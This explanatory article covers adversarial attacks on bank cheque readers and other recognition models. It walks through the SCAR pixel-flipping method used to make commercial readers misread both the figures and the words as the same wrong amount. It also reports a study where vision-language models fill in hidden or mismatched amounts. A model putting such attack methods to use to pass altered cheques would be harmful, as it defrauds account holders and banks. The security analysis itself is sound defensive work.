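# AI security in banking: how cheque readers and other recognition models can be manipulated into accepting fraud

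## How banks use machine learning to read cheques and decide what to accept

Banks use machine learning, software that learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer, to make many small decisions. Document-extraction models pull the supplier, total and date from an invoice or form and pass them on for payment. Identity models compare a face, voice or signature with a record of the real customer. Payment-scoring models score each card purchase or transfer by how suspicious it looks, and the bank blocks or questions those above a cut-off. Cheque readers, the oldest of the group, read the amount from a picture of a cheque.

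In all of these, the input comes from a stranger who may profit from a wrong answer. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* lists the kinds of fraud already in use: forged documents, fake invoices, synthetic faces and voices meant to fool biometric checks, and payments that imitate normal behaviour closely enough to get past a scoring model.

Cheque use has long been declining, but the sums remain very large. The Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)* (July 2026) reports 9.2 billion US cheque payments in 2024, worth $24.45 trillion. Excluding wire transfers, cheques made up 4% of noncash payments by number and 17% by value, down from 59% and 67% in 2000. People have stopped writing small cheques, so the average cheque grew from $945 to $2,653 over the same period, and a single misread or forged cheque now puts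 more money at risk. The Federal Reserve counts 2.8 billion cheques that passed through its own banks in 2025, at an average of $2,908. It is unclear how long the Federal Reserve's cheque service will last, as a notice in the Federal Register (2025) asked the public about options ranging from heavy new investment to substantially winding it down.

### From photograph to cleared payment

Suppose a customer deposits a $100 cheque by photographing it with a phone, which banks call remote deposit. The customer's bank is the depositary bank, and the cheque writer's bank is the paying bank. *Check Image Analysis*, a guide in the Federal Reserve's toolkit against cheque fraud, divides the process into capture, data extraction, validation, fraud detection and a decision.

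At capture, software finds the edges of the cheque in the colour photograph, corrects the perspective to make the cheque a flat rectangle, and discards the colour. It then usually binarises the image, turning every pixel pure black or pure white. The simplest method uses one cut-off, so that on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, pixels below 128 turn black and the rest turn white. Binarisation separates ink from background but loses information, since a faint grey mark either vanishes or comes out as black as the handwriting next to it.

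The MICR (magnetic ink character recognition) line is a row of oddly shaped numerals printed in magnetic ink along the bottom of the cheque. It contains a routing number that identifies the paying bank, the account number, and the cheque number. A sorting machine can detect the magnetic ink, but software that has only a photograph must recognise the numerals by their shapes. Because the line is always at the bottom, some systems also use it to check the image's orientation. If they can read the line confidently, the image is the right way up.

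Next, the system reads the amount, which appears on the cheque once in numerals (the courtesy amount) and once in words (the legal amount). The words normally prevail if the two conflict. In the classic design, one model reads the numerals (courtesy amount recognition, or CAR) and another reads the words (legal amount recognition, or LAR). *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) reports that in commercial products, each model returns a short list of probable amounts with a confidence score for each. The cheque goes through if the top answers match, such as 100 and "one hundred", and neither score is low. Otherwise, the system flags it.

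Reading the amount in both words and figures helps catch errors if the two readings go wrong independently. *Automatic Recognition of Legal Amounts on Indian Bank Cheques* reports the general view that they largely do. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader gets 2% of cheques wrong, independently of the other. Both will then be wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cheques, or 4 in 10,000, and on most of those they will give different amounts, so comparing them will still reveal the error. The comparison is a very good defence against accidental errors, but a much weaker one against a person who causes both readers to make the same mistake, as Balkanski and colleagues did with commercial software.

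Some newer systems read the two amounts less independently. *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, examines vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Such a model can read both amounts in a single pass, so the two readings being compared come from the same model. This is simpler for a bank, and Fortune (2025) reported that BNY saw general-purpose models as a way to get rid of bespoke tools and vendors. At U.S. Bank, Halder, Tong and Wu (2025), in *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)*, combined two general-purpose models to locate the signature, the MICR line, the payee and both amounts on about a hundred test cheques, without training either model on cheques.

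Someone has to decide how high a confidence score must be for the system to accept a reading without a clerk's review. A higher threshold lets fewer wrong amounts through but sends more good cheques to clerks, which raises labour costs. The sources describe this general design much better than they describe any particular bank's threshold. Choi and colleagues call referral to a person "one possible safeguard" and state that their study establishes no bank's policy or threshold.

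The first neural-network readers, in the 1990s, show how the trade-off worked in practice. (A neural network is a model made of layers of simple numerical units whose connections are adjusted during training.) *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, describes a system from AT&T Labs that found zones of the cheque that might contain the amount, cut the ink into pieces, and scored each plausible grouping of pieces as each possible character. It then dropped every string that could not be a sum of money and kept the best-scoring string that was left. It calculated a confidence score by comparing that string with all the remaining candidates together. On a natural mix of business and personal cheques, the system read 50% correctly, rejected 49% and got 1% wrong, so about one in 51 of the cheques it accepted had the wrong amount. It was still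 worth buying because clerks no longer had to key in the amounts on half the cheques. A bank began using it in June 1996. The group's longer 1998 paper, which made the underlying network (LeNet-5) famous, reported 82% correct, 17% rejected and 1% wrong on 646 machine-printed business cheques. By then the reader was handling millions of cheques a day. At first it read only the courtesy amount and did not compare it with the amount written in words.

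CAR and LAR can correctly read the amount on a forged cheque, so other software has to detect the forgery. *Check Fraud* (2026), a set of staff slides from the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, lists automated checks that examine the cheque's printed stock, compare the signature with archived ones, analyse the handwriting style, and compare the two amounts. The slides are not a statement of FDIC policy. Banks also cap the size of mobile deposits and check whether the same cheque has been presented through another channel. A false acceptance occurs when any of these systems approves an item it should have refused. A patent, *Systems and methods for developing and verifying image processing standards*, describes a way to measure such errors in remote deposit by running each vendor's engine on the same set of test images, counting the false acceptances and false rejections, and comparing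 the total with a minimum standard.

If the $100 cheque passes these checks, the depositary bank credits the customer's account and decides when the customer may spend the money. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation CC limits how long the bank can hold the money, with exceptions. The FDIC slides present one exception, "reasonable cause to doubt collectability", as a tool banks can use against fraud.

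Meanwhile, the cheque still has to reach the paying bank, though the paper usually stays where it is. The Check 21 Act, a US law of 2003, gave a printed copy of the image the same standing as the original, and banks now mostly exchange images and data. The Reserve Banks and private competitors carry the information and the funds between banks. In 2024 the Reserve Banks handled just under 3.0 billion commercial cheques, about two in five of the 7.1 billion that moved between banks. Another 2.2 billion did not have to move because payer and payee used the same bank. The paying bank then takes the money from the writer's account or returns the cheque. A return can arrive after the payee has withdrawn the money, and much cheque fraud depends on that delay.

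### Adversarial examples

Bad handwriting, creases and poor light cause accidental misreadings, whereas an adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts this broad definition from earlier work by Ian Goodfellow and others. It points out that many papers use the term more narrowly, for a slightly altered copy of an input that the model had handled correctly (the alteration is called a perturbation). The broad definition suits banking better because a fraudster may well alter a genuine cheque slightly, but can also fabricate one.

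How can a small perturbation change a model's answer? A toy model makes it easy to see. Imagine a reader that must decide whether a patch of 100 grey pixels shows a 1 or a 7. Every pixel has a brightness *x* between 0 and 1, and a fixed weight *w*, which is +0.1 for half the pixels and −0.1 for the other half. The model multiplies each brightness by its weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀

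A positive score means 7 and a negative score means 1. This is a linear classifier, about the simplest model there is.

Suppose an unaltered picture of a 1 scores −0.4. If no pixel is already at the end of its range, an attacker can brighten every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and darken every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change adds only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the score, but all hundred together add 0.5. This raises the score from −0.4 to +0.1, so the model classifies the picture as a 7. No pixel has changed by more than a twentieth of its range, and a person would still see a 1.

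Random noise of the same strength would almost never do this. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down by 0.05, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.005 × √100 = 0.05, an eighth of the distance to zero. The gap widens as images get bigger. With 10,000 pixels and weights of the same size, the coordinated changes would shift the score a hundred times as much, while random ones would typically shift it only ten times as much. A cheque reader can therefore handle smudges and bad photographs for years and still misread a cheque altered by someone who knows which way each pixel moves the score. Real readers are not linear, but many respond to small changes enough like a linear model that the effects still add up this way. Researchers still disagree about how much of the phenomenon this explains.

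Binarisation undermines this attack because a shift of 0.05 disappears when the software rounds the pixel to black or white, unless the pixel was already close to the cut-off. In a black-and-white version of the toy example, the attacker has to flip whole pixels. Each well-chosen flip moves the score by 0.1, so five flips are enough to raise it from −0.4 to +0.1. This changes far fewer pixels, but Balkanski and colleagues stress that the alteration is hard to hide, because faint tints are not possible and a stray black dot on white paper is easy to spot.

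### What describes an attacker

Whether any of this threatens a bank depends on who is attacking and what they can do. Gilmer and colleagues complain that papers on defences tend to leave this vague or assume limits on the attacker that match no real security problem.

Attacks differ in their goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong output, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any error. Cheque fraud by misreading is a demanding targeted attack, because CAR and LAR must both return the same wrong amount with high confidence. If CAR misreads the numerals but LAR reads the words correctly, the cheque goes to a clerk and the attacker gains nothing. A fraud filter on card payments is easier to attack in this respect because it has only two outputs, so any error on a fraudulent payment lets it through.

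Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. White-box access means knowing the model's internals, which in the toy model are its hundred weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, which vary in how much they reveal. Balkanski and colleagues licensed the cheque software and could see its confidence scores but not its internals. Someone using a banking app normally learns much less, perhaps only whether the deposit went through.

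An attacker who can't see a model's internals can still learn about it through queries, which are inputs submitted to see what the model returns. If the toy model's score is visible, 101 queries reveal the whole model, one for the original picture and one for each of the 100 pixels with that pixel slightly changed. Real models require more queries. Submitting thousands to a copy of the software in a laboratory is feasible, though it takes considerable effort. Against a live bank, each query is an attempted deposit into a named account and leaves a record. A bank can therefore make the attack harder without changing the model by limiting attempts or hiding the scores.

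Finally, Gilmer and colleagues arrange the permitted changes to the input on a scale. The strictest rule allows only changes that nobody could detect. Looser rules require only that the content stay the same or that the input look unsuspicious, and the loosest allows any change. Studies of black-and-white images often limit the number of pixels that may differ from the original. How strict the rule should be for a cheque depends on the bank's procedures. A visible alteration may not thwart the attack if nobody looks at cheques that the software accepts with confidence, but it may if a clerk samples them or the account holder opens the image a week later. An attacker who works on paper must also make a change that survives being photographed and binarised.

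Gilmer and colleagues argue that studying adversarial examples may miss what matters about a system's security if attackers have an easier way to reach the same goal without causing a model error. This concern applies to cheques, because a thief who washes the ink off a stolen cheque and writes in a larger sum does not need to fool CAR or LAR.

Everything above concerns a model already in use. Someone could also tamper with the examples a model learns from to build a fault into it, which researchers call training-set poisoning. This usually requires access to data that the bank or its supplier controls, whereas attacking a model in use requires only the ability to submit an input, which every customer has. Gilmer and colleagues treat poisoning as a separate problem. The cases that follow concern models in use, and none involves tampering with the training data.

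## The 2020 attack that made cheque readers see the wrong amount

A bank that compares the numerals on a cheque with the words relies on two models not making the same mistake. In 2020 Balkanski and colleagues tried to cause that mistake in commercial cheque readers, which they licensed from companies that supply most of the major US banks. They changed a few pixels in the images of 111 cheques, and on 19 of them the software misread both amounts as the same wrong figure. They ran the software themselves and did not report depositing any cheques at a real bank.

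All six researchers worked at Robust Intelligence, a company with a commercial interest in the result. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2021) sought a patent, *Detection and Mitigation of Cyber Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, on software that detects images altered in this way. The numbers may still be right, but this interest is a reason to examine the test conditions closely, especially as the paper does not name the products tested.

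### Why black-and-white images are hard to alter unnoticed

According to a patent application by Balkanski and colleagues, attacks on colour or grey images usually change a pixel by between 1/255 and 10/255 of its range, too little for the eye to notice. In a binarised image, every pixel is either black or white, so flipping one changes it by the whole range, at least 25 times as much.

Methods built for greyscale images do not carry over to black-and-white ones. Rounding each pixel to black or white erases a faint perturbation, as in the toy model earlier. Bigger steps do flip pixels, but a method that adjusts every pixel then flips a great many of them and fills the page with specks.

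The attacker therefore wants to flip as few pixels as possible. Let *F*(*x*)ᵧ be the confidence score that a reader gives to the correct answer *y* for an image *x*. The attacker looks for an image that differs from *x* in at most *k* pixels and has the lowest possible score for *y*. Trying every combination is impractical, because a standard test digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose seven of them.

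### Searching along the edges of the ink

Balkanski and colleagues used a greedy search, which takes the best single step available and never plans further ahead. It flips one pixel, queries the reader for the new score, puts the pixel back and moves on to the next. The gain from a pixel *p* is the amount by which its flip lowers the score of the correct answer:

gain(*p*) = *F*(*x*)ᵧ − *F*(*x* with *p* flipped)ᵧ

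After trying every pixel, the search keeps the flip with the largest gain and starts another round from the altered image. Seven rounds on a 784-pixel digit take at most 5,488 queries.

This simple version fools models but leaves black dots in the middle of white paper. The improved version, which Balkanski and colleagues call SCAR, may change only pixels on the edge of the ink, where at least one of a pixel's eight neighbours is the opposite colour. Flipping one of these makes a pen stroke slightly thicker or thinner. SCAR needs a few more flips, but they are much harder to see.

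A tiny invented digit shows the procedure. Here is a 1 on a grid of five rows and five columns, with # for black and a dot for white:

```
original    one flip    two flips
 ...#.       ..##.       .###.
 ...#.       ...#.       ...#.
 ...#.       ...#.       ...#.
 ...#.       ...#.       ...#.
 ...#.       ...#.       ...#.
```

Suppose the reader scores this picture 0.90 for a 1 and 0.08 for a 7. The five black pixels and the ten white ones beside them lie on an edge, so the search tries flipping each of these fifteen. Blackening the pixel to the left of the stroke's top lowers the score for 1 the most, to 0.70, so the search keeps that flip. The new black pixel turns two more white pixels into edge pixels. In the next round, the search blackens one of them, the next pixel along the top row. The score for 1 drops to 0.44 and the score for 7 rises to 0.53, so the reader now classifies the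 picture as a 7.

The cheque images in the experiment were about 1,000 pixels wide. At that size, two extra pixels at the corner of a stroke look like ordinary ink, so a person might well agree with the cheque reader.

SCAR also reduces the number of queries it needs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gains, and a pixel with a large gain in one round often has a large gain in the next. Each new round therefore starts by testing the neighbours of the pixel just flipped and the pixels that had large gains earlier. If one of them has a large enough gain, SCAR flips it and skips the rest. In the example, a full second round would take 17 queries, but this shortcut can finish it in five or six.

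### Making both amounts wrong in the same way

Because the software flags any cheque on which CAR and LAR read different amounts, the attacker has to find one wrong amount that both will read. On an unaltered cheque, the true amount gets nearly all of the score, and other amounts get tiny scores or are left off the software's short lists. The true amount may be the only one on both the CAR and LAR lists.

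Balkanski and colleagues dealt with this in two stages. They first ran SCAR on each field as an untargeted attack, which weakened the true amount and moved other amounts up the lists. They then took the lower of each wrong amount's two scores and chose the amount for which this lower score was highest. Suppose, with invented figures for a $401 cheque, that 901 now scores 0.30 on the numerals and 0.02 on the words, while 701 scores 0.20 and 0.15. The rule picks 701, even though 901 scores higher on the numerals, because 701's lower score is 0.15 and 901's is only 0.02. They then ran a targeted version of SCAR on each field separately, this time keeping the flips that raised the chosen amount's score.

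A fraudster using this method can target only an amount that both models already rank as a possibility once the true reading has weakened. Besides a $401 cheque read as $701, the paper shows cheques for $562, $72 and $2 that the software read as $862, $92 and $3. Each error replaces one digit and the matching word, for a profit of $1 to $300. The selection rule gives no priority to larger amounts, and the paper does not report how many of the 19 errors would have paid the depositor more than the cheque was worth.

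### The results on cheques

The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. Balkanski and colleagues call a success high-confidence if the wrong amount scores at least 50% in both fields, and they report that 76.5% of the successes met this standard. That is roughly 13% of all the cheques they tried. The 76.5% figure doesn't match a whole number of cheques, since 14 of 19 would be 73.7% and 15 of 19 would be 78.9%. On the $401 cheque, 701 scored at least 80% in both fields.

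| Field | Average queries | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals (CAR) | 1,615 | 11.77 |
| Words (LAR) | 8,757 | 14.85 |

In total, the attack averaged more than 10,000 queries and fewer than 27 changed pixels per cheque, in an image that contains hundreds of thousands of pixels. These averages cover only the high-confidence successes and exclude the 92 cheques the search failed to break.

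The success rate is a rough estimate because the test used only 111 cheques. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 25%, and the researchers do not explain how they picked them. The researchers also set the 50% threshold themselves rather than using a bank's. A bank with a stricter threshold would have sent some of the 19 cheques to a clerk, but it is unclear how many.

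### Single digits, and a reader of printed words

Simpler readers were far easier to fool. Balkanski and colleagues trained several models on binarised handwritten digits and attacked 100 digits that each model had read correctly. On a typical neural network, the simple greedy search changed the answer for 80% of the digits by flipping seven pixels or fewer, and SCAR did nearly as well with far fewer queries. Both attacks eventually succeeded on nearly every image.

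An older method called SimBA, which flips pixels at random and keeps the flips that help, did much worse. It stalled at about 40% on the same network because it reached the limit on changed pixels, which was one-fifth of the average number of ink pixels in a character.

The researchers then tested Tesseract, a popular open-source program for reading printed text. They chose 100 four-letter words that Tesseract had read correctly and counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract returned a different word from the English dictionary. Flipping a single pixel was enough for about half of the words. "Cape" became "tape", "full" became "fall" and "deep" became "sleep". SCAR failed on about a quarter of the words, probably because many misspellings are not words, so the nearest other dictionary word can be several letters away. Pointwise, an older method that scatters random specks and then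 removes as many as it can, had the highest success rate on Tesseract.

The attack depends heavily on which pixels it flips. In an image of the word "idle", most single-pixel flips raised Tesseract's score for the correct word, and only a few lowered it. Tesseract would probably still read "idle" correctly if the scan had random dirt on it, but SCAR needed only five flips to make it read "die".

SCAR's success rate fell from nearly 100% on digits to 17.1% on cheques. Balkanski and colleagues attribute the drop to the second reading, and another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained a reader on handwritten amounts from Uruguayan bank cheques, in numerals only, and its results under attack resembled those on single digits, so cheque handwriting alone was not a great obstacle. But the commercial products may also contain better models, and the paper does not report how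 often SCAR fooled their CAR or LAR alone, so it is still unknown how much of the protection came from comparing the two readings.

### Classifiers that provably resist large changes

Balkanski and colleagues also proved that no attack can guarantee success with a few flips against every possible classifier. Their first theorem concerns black-and-white images of *d* pixels that a model must sort into *m* classes. They show that there is a linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after any set of up to

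*d*/4 − ½√(2*d* ln *m*)

flips. For a 28-by-28 image and ten classes this comes to 196 − 30, or about 166 pixels, more than a fifth of the picture.

The proof gives each class a template, a random pattern of black and white pixels, and has the classifier assign every image to the template it matches best. Two random patterns differ in about half of their pixels, so an image identical to its own template is about *d*/2 flips away from any other template. An attacker has to cover half of that distance, about *d*/4 flips, before another template matches better. The square-root term accounts for pairs of templates that happen to be closer together than average.

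The second theorem covers a random image instead of the most robust one. For some classifier with two classes, changing the label of such an image takes at least √*d*/8 flips on average. The classifier in the proof mostly just checks whether over half of the pixels are white. The bound grows with image size, but it is only 3.5 flips for a 28-by-28 image.

Neither result protects a bank. The first theorem guarantees only one attack-resistant image per class, and that image is a template that looks like television static. The "random images" in the second theorem are also static. A classifier that sorts static is no use for reading cheques. A real reader has to respond to small marks, because a short stroke may be all that separates a 1 from a 7, and it learns from examples which marks matter. The proofs leave open whether anyone can train a reader that is both accurate and this robust, and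 none of the readers that Balkanski and colleagues tested was both.

### What the attacker had to have

Greedy search works only if the attacker can see how the score changes. In the example above, the first flip left the answer at 1, so a bank customer who saw only whether a deposit went through would have learned nothing from it.

An attacker might avoid this by preparing the image on a private copy of the software and then making a single deposit. This is more worrying because the bank would never see the 10,000 queries. The attacker would need a licensed or stolen copy, and Balkanski and colleagues describe access to these products as limited and the cost per query as significant. The bank's software would also have to misread the altered image in the same way as the private copy.

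Evidence from other text readers suggests that an attack built for one product often would not work on a different one. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) built adversarial examples on one model and tested them on Tesseract. Tesseract still made errors, but it returned the intended wrong text far less often, and an unintended error is no use on a cheque. No one has published a test of whether SCAR's cheques that fool one commercial reader also fool another, or even a different version of the same product.

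The search is much harder without scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that turns a picture of a page into text, using only the text it returned. They measured how much that text differed from the original transcription and used the difference in place of a score. In a pilot, none of the nine pages in their untargeted test produced text different enough to count as a success, and their targeted attacks failed to produce the text they wanted. On a separate demonstration page, the model repeated itself until its output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411, but that would not help a fraudster who wants it to read 701. The pilot is weak evidence, though, because Sun and colleagues allowed at most 181 queries per page, about a sixtieth of the number used in a successful attack on a cheque.

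### Whether the changes survive a camera or scanner

SCAR alters the binarised image, a step after the cheque would have been photographed. To use it on paper, someone would have to print the altered cheque and hope that the same pixels came out black or white as before when a phone photographed it. If a six-inch cheque fills an image 1,000 pixels wide, one pixel covers about 0.15 mm of paper. A slight tilt of the phone or a different shadow can move the edge of a pen stroke by that much.

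Four years earlier, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, had argued that such problems made cheques safe. They printed and scanned a digit to see how the process distorted it, then imitated those distortions in software and applied them to 20,000 adversarial examples, all of which had previously fooled their neural network. Half came from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel's value by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes a misreading more likely. The other half came from the fast gradient value method, which changes the more influential pixels by larger amounts. The table gives the share that the network read correctly after each treatment.

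| Treatment | Gradient sign | Gradient value |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| Added noise | 28.4% | 57.8% |
| Blur | 58.6% | 64.8% |
| Crop and resize | 78.3% | 76.2% |
| All four together | 79.7% | 71.3% |
| Binarisation alone | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Graese and colleagues concluded that for text, adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". Their most impressive figure, 99.2% for binarisation, is barely relevant to the later attack because it concerns faint grey perturbations, which rounding to black or white removes. SCAR's changes are already fully black or white, so rounding leaves them in place.

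The figures for shifting, blurring and cropping are more relevant. A single pixel sticking out from the edge of a stroke could easily vanish in a blur. But these distortions were simulated, and the perturbations were not designed to withstand them. Even so, between 20% and 30% of the adversarial examples fooled the network after all four.

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, designed their attack to work through a scanner and used real paper. They had white-box access to Tesseract and started with digital images, which they altered to try to make it read 120 words as their opposites. In most of the 16 fonts, they succeeded with more than 90% of the words. They also altered a picture of an email so that Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" and "5 minutes" as "50 minutes".

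To test the attack on paper, the researchers searched for a perturbation that would still work after the image was resized, and kept adjusting it until the model predicted the wrong word with very high confidence. When they printed the result and scanned it back in, Tesseract read "Superiority" as "inferiority". The perturbation was about five times as large as in their digital examples, and the word looked dirty.

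Attacking on paper is difficult because a small perturbation may not survive the scanner, but Tesseract rejects noisy images. Song and Shmatikov found that it rejected more images as the perturbation grew. They concluded that these rejections largely defeat the known ways of making printed adversarial examples, although a few get through. Their perturbations also failed on other text readers, one of which removed almost all of the change by converting its input to black and white. Because Tesseract's reading of a word depends on the words around it, they had to create each altered word anew for each document.

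Attack methods have improved since then. Researchers with white-box access to a licence-plate detector have made printed images that still mislead it when photographed with a phone. Nobody has published the same result for a cheque, where the system would have to misread the amount in both figures and words from a photograph, and get the same wrong amount from each.

However, Balkanski and colleagues point out, without testing it, that a digital image may reach a bank's software without anyone printing a cheque. Graese and colleagues had already made an exception for this case, giving the example of a customer who changes the amount going into their own account. If the altered image arrives intact, the scanning experiments are no evidence that the attack would fail. The bank's own software might still resize or compress the image, which could disturb the pixels, but neither paper measured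 how often this would stop the attack.

However the image arrives, anyone who looks at it still sees $401. The cheque's writer will see $701 leave the account and can compare that with the image. The depositor therefore has to withdraw the money before someone complains, from an account the bank can trace. Ordinary forgery is a much easier way to get to the same point.

### Later work

Researchers have continued to attack text readers, but they appear to have published no attacks on the commercial cheque software. In *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*, Bayram and Barner (2022) developed another method for black-and-white images and named cheque readers among the systems that depend on such images. They tested it on two data sets and three classification networks. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*,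 Beerens and Higham developed targeted and untargeted attacks on newer readers built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Choi and colleagues studied the two amounts on cheques, but they were looking for errors that arise without an attacker.

No one appears to have independently replicated the 2020 result on a commercial cheque reader, and no vendor appears to have responded publicly. The software has presumably changed since then, so a bank would have to test its current reader to find out whether it has the same weakness.

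## Language models that report matching amounts on mismatched cheques

The 2020 attack needed thousands of queries per cheque to make two separate readers return the same wrong amount. A vision-language model that reads both amounts can produce a false match with no attacker involved. Choi and colleagues at BNY gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet images of cheques on which the amounts in numerals and words disagreed. The models reported the same amount for both on roughly 4% to 10% of these cheques. Software that compares the two reported amounts would not detect the mismatch.

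### How one model can lose the independence of two readings

In the older design, CAR receives only the numerals and LAR only the words, whereas a vision-language model usually receives the whole cheque. It writes its answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the picture and everything it has already written, so the first amount is part of its input when it writes the second. The model has presumably also learned from its training data that the two amounts on a cheque almost always match.

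An invented example shows how strong this expectation can be. Suppose a cheque has "twenty" in words and a badly written 17 in numerals. The strokes look four times as much like 17 as like 20, so a reader that saw only the numerals would answer 17. Suppose also that 99% of cheques have matching amounts, and that 1% of the mismatched cheques with "twenty" in words have 17 in numerals. Given only the words, the odds of 20 against 17 are 0.99 to 0.0001, or 9,900 to 1. The strokes cut those odds by a factor of four, to 2,475 to 1, so a reader that uses everything on the cheque should answer 20.

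Guessing that the two amounts match is sensible for a cheque picked at random, but banks compare them to catch the rare cheque on which they differ. A language model does not explicitly calculate how likely a match is, but training that rewards likely answers pushes it towards the same guess.

Vision-language models can also correct ordinary text when they should copy it. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on printed pages, for example by turning "problem" into "prbolem", and asked 15 systems to transcribe the pages. The two conventional text readers never restored a scrambled English word to its original spelling. Among the vision-language models, such restorations made up 27% of the mistakes on scrambled English words for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for olmOCR-2-7B, but none for Gemini-3-Flash, so a language model can avoid this error.

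Models are more likely to guess when writing is illegible. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), which introduces a test of models on blurred and partly covered documents, attributes this partly to training that assumes a clean image. A model trained that way is rarely trained to answer that it cannot read something.

### What counts as a false match

Choi and colleagues took their main sample from a public collection of labelled cheques from the United States, Singapore and India. They kept 243 cheques whose labels give unequal values for the two amounts. Only 124 of these have labels for both amounts. The other 119 have a label for just one, and the researchers counted the missing label as zero.

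An amount can be on the cheque even if its label is missing. If 20 is written in both places on such a cheque, a model that correctly reports 20 twice is marked wrong. The 124 cheques with two labels are therefore the better evidence. The researchers also tested 598 mismatched cheques from two collections of Indian cheques, but only with the whole, unaltered image.

They call the problem "CARLAR influence", after CAR and LAR. Their measure of it is a false agreement rate:

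false agreement rate = cheques on which the model gives the same value twice ÷ all cheques in the sample

A perfect reader would score 0% on the 124 cheques with two labels, provided the labels are right. It might score higher on the full set of 243, because some cheques with a missing label may show the same amount twice. The table shows how the measure treats possible answers for a cheque with 17 in numerals and 20 in words.

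| Numerals reported | Words reported | False agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 20 | No, both readings are right |
| 12 | 20 | No, the numerals are wrong but the mismatch remains visible |
| 20 | 20 | Yes |
| 17 | 17 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | Yes, though the model may simply have found no amount |

The size of a reading error does not show whether it hides a mismatch. If a cheque's two amounts are 17 and 20, misreading the 17 as 20 is an error of 3 and makes the amounts match, while misreading it as 12 is an error of 5 but leaves them different. Choi and colleagues also report a stricter version of their measure that excludes pairs of zeros. They caution that a match does not prove that the model copied one amount from the other.

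If a model reports both the words and the numerals as $20 when only the words say so, the bank will still pay the legally correct amount, because the words normally prevail. But the bank gets no warning that the cheque's writer made a mistake or that somebody altered the cheque. If a criminal changed the words and left the numerals alone, the bank pays the altered sum.

### Ten ways of showing the model a cheque

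The researchers presented the 243 cheques in ten ways, to see how false agreement changed with what the model could see.

| What the model saw | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cheque | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Whole cheque, coloured boxes around both amounts | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Whole cheque twice, a box around one amount each time | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| A separate crop for each amount | 2.9% | 5.3% |
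| Numerals from a crop, words from the whole cheque | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Words from a crop, numerals from the whole cheque | 16.0% | 15.2% |
| Each amount hidden in turn | 19.8% | 13.6% |
| Numerals hidden, words from the whole cheque | 73.7% | 49.0% |
| Words hidden, numerals from the whole cheque | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Whole cheque under a numbered grid | 39.1% | 24.3% |

On the whole cheque, GPT-4.1 reported 13 false matches and Claude reported 14, but 12 of GPT-4.1's were among the 124 cheques with two labels, compared with five of Claude's. The rates on that stricter sample are 9.7% for GPT-4.1 (95% interval about 5% to 15%) and 4.0% for Claude (about 1% to 8%). Claude's other nine matches involve a missing label, so some of them may not be errors. On the Indian cheques, GPT-4.1 scored 6.0% and 5.0%, and Claude scored 4.0% and 4.8%.

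These figures are all shares of mismatched cheques. The study does not address how many real cheques have mismatched amounts. If one in a thousand did, a model with a false agreement rate of 5% would miss the discrepancy on five of every 100,000 cheques.

False agreement was most common when the numerals were hidden behind a black box and the models were asked for them anyway. The right response was to give no amount. GPT-4.1 instead gave the same amount as it gave for the words on almost three-quarters of the cheques, and Claude did so on about half. The figures for the stricter sample were similar, at 71.0% and 52.4%. When the words were hidden instead, false agreement stayed close to its level on cheques with nothing hidden. The models seem much more likely to fill in numerals from the words than the reverse.

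A second measure supports this. Choi and colleagues calculated how far a model's answer for the numerals had moved towards the amount in words:

drift = (numerals reported − true numerals) ÷ (true words − true numerals)

On the cheque for 17 and 20, an answer of 18 gives a drift of one-third, and an answer of 20 gives a drift of 1. When the researchers hid each amount in turn, the median drift was 1.0 for both models, even after they removed the false matches. When the whole cheque was visible, the average drift was 0.02 for GPT-4.1 and 0.04 for Claude. The models' answers seldom moved towards the words when the numerals were visible.

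Reading the numerals from a separate crop nearly eliminated false agreement, leaving one case for GPT-4.1 and four for Claude. This is consistent with the idea that a model cannot use words it cannot see to fill in the numerals, but it does not prove it. The researchers cut every cheque at the same coordinates, and a crop that missed the numerals would also produce few matches. The rate of false agreement also does not measure whether the readings were right. When the researchers instead cropped the words and left the numerals on the whole cheque, the rate rose to about 15%. Choi and colleagues do not establish why, and they acknowledge that a crop and a black box change the image in other ways.

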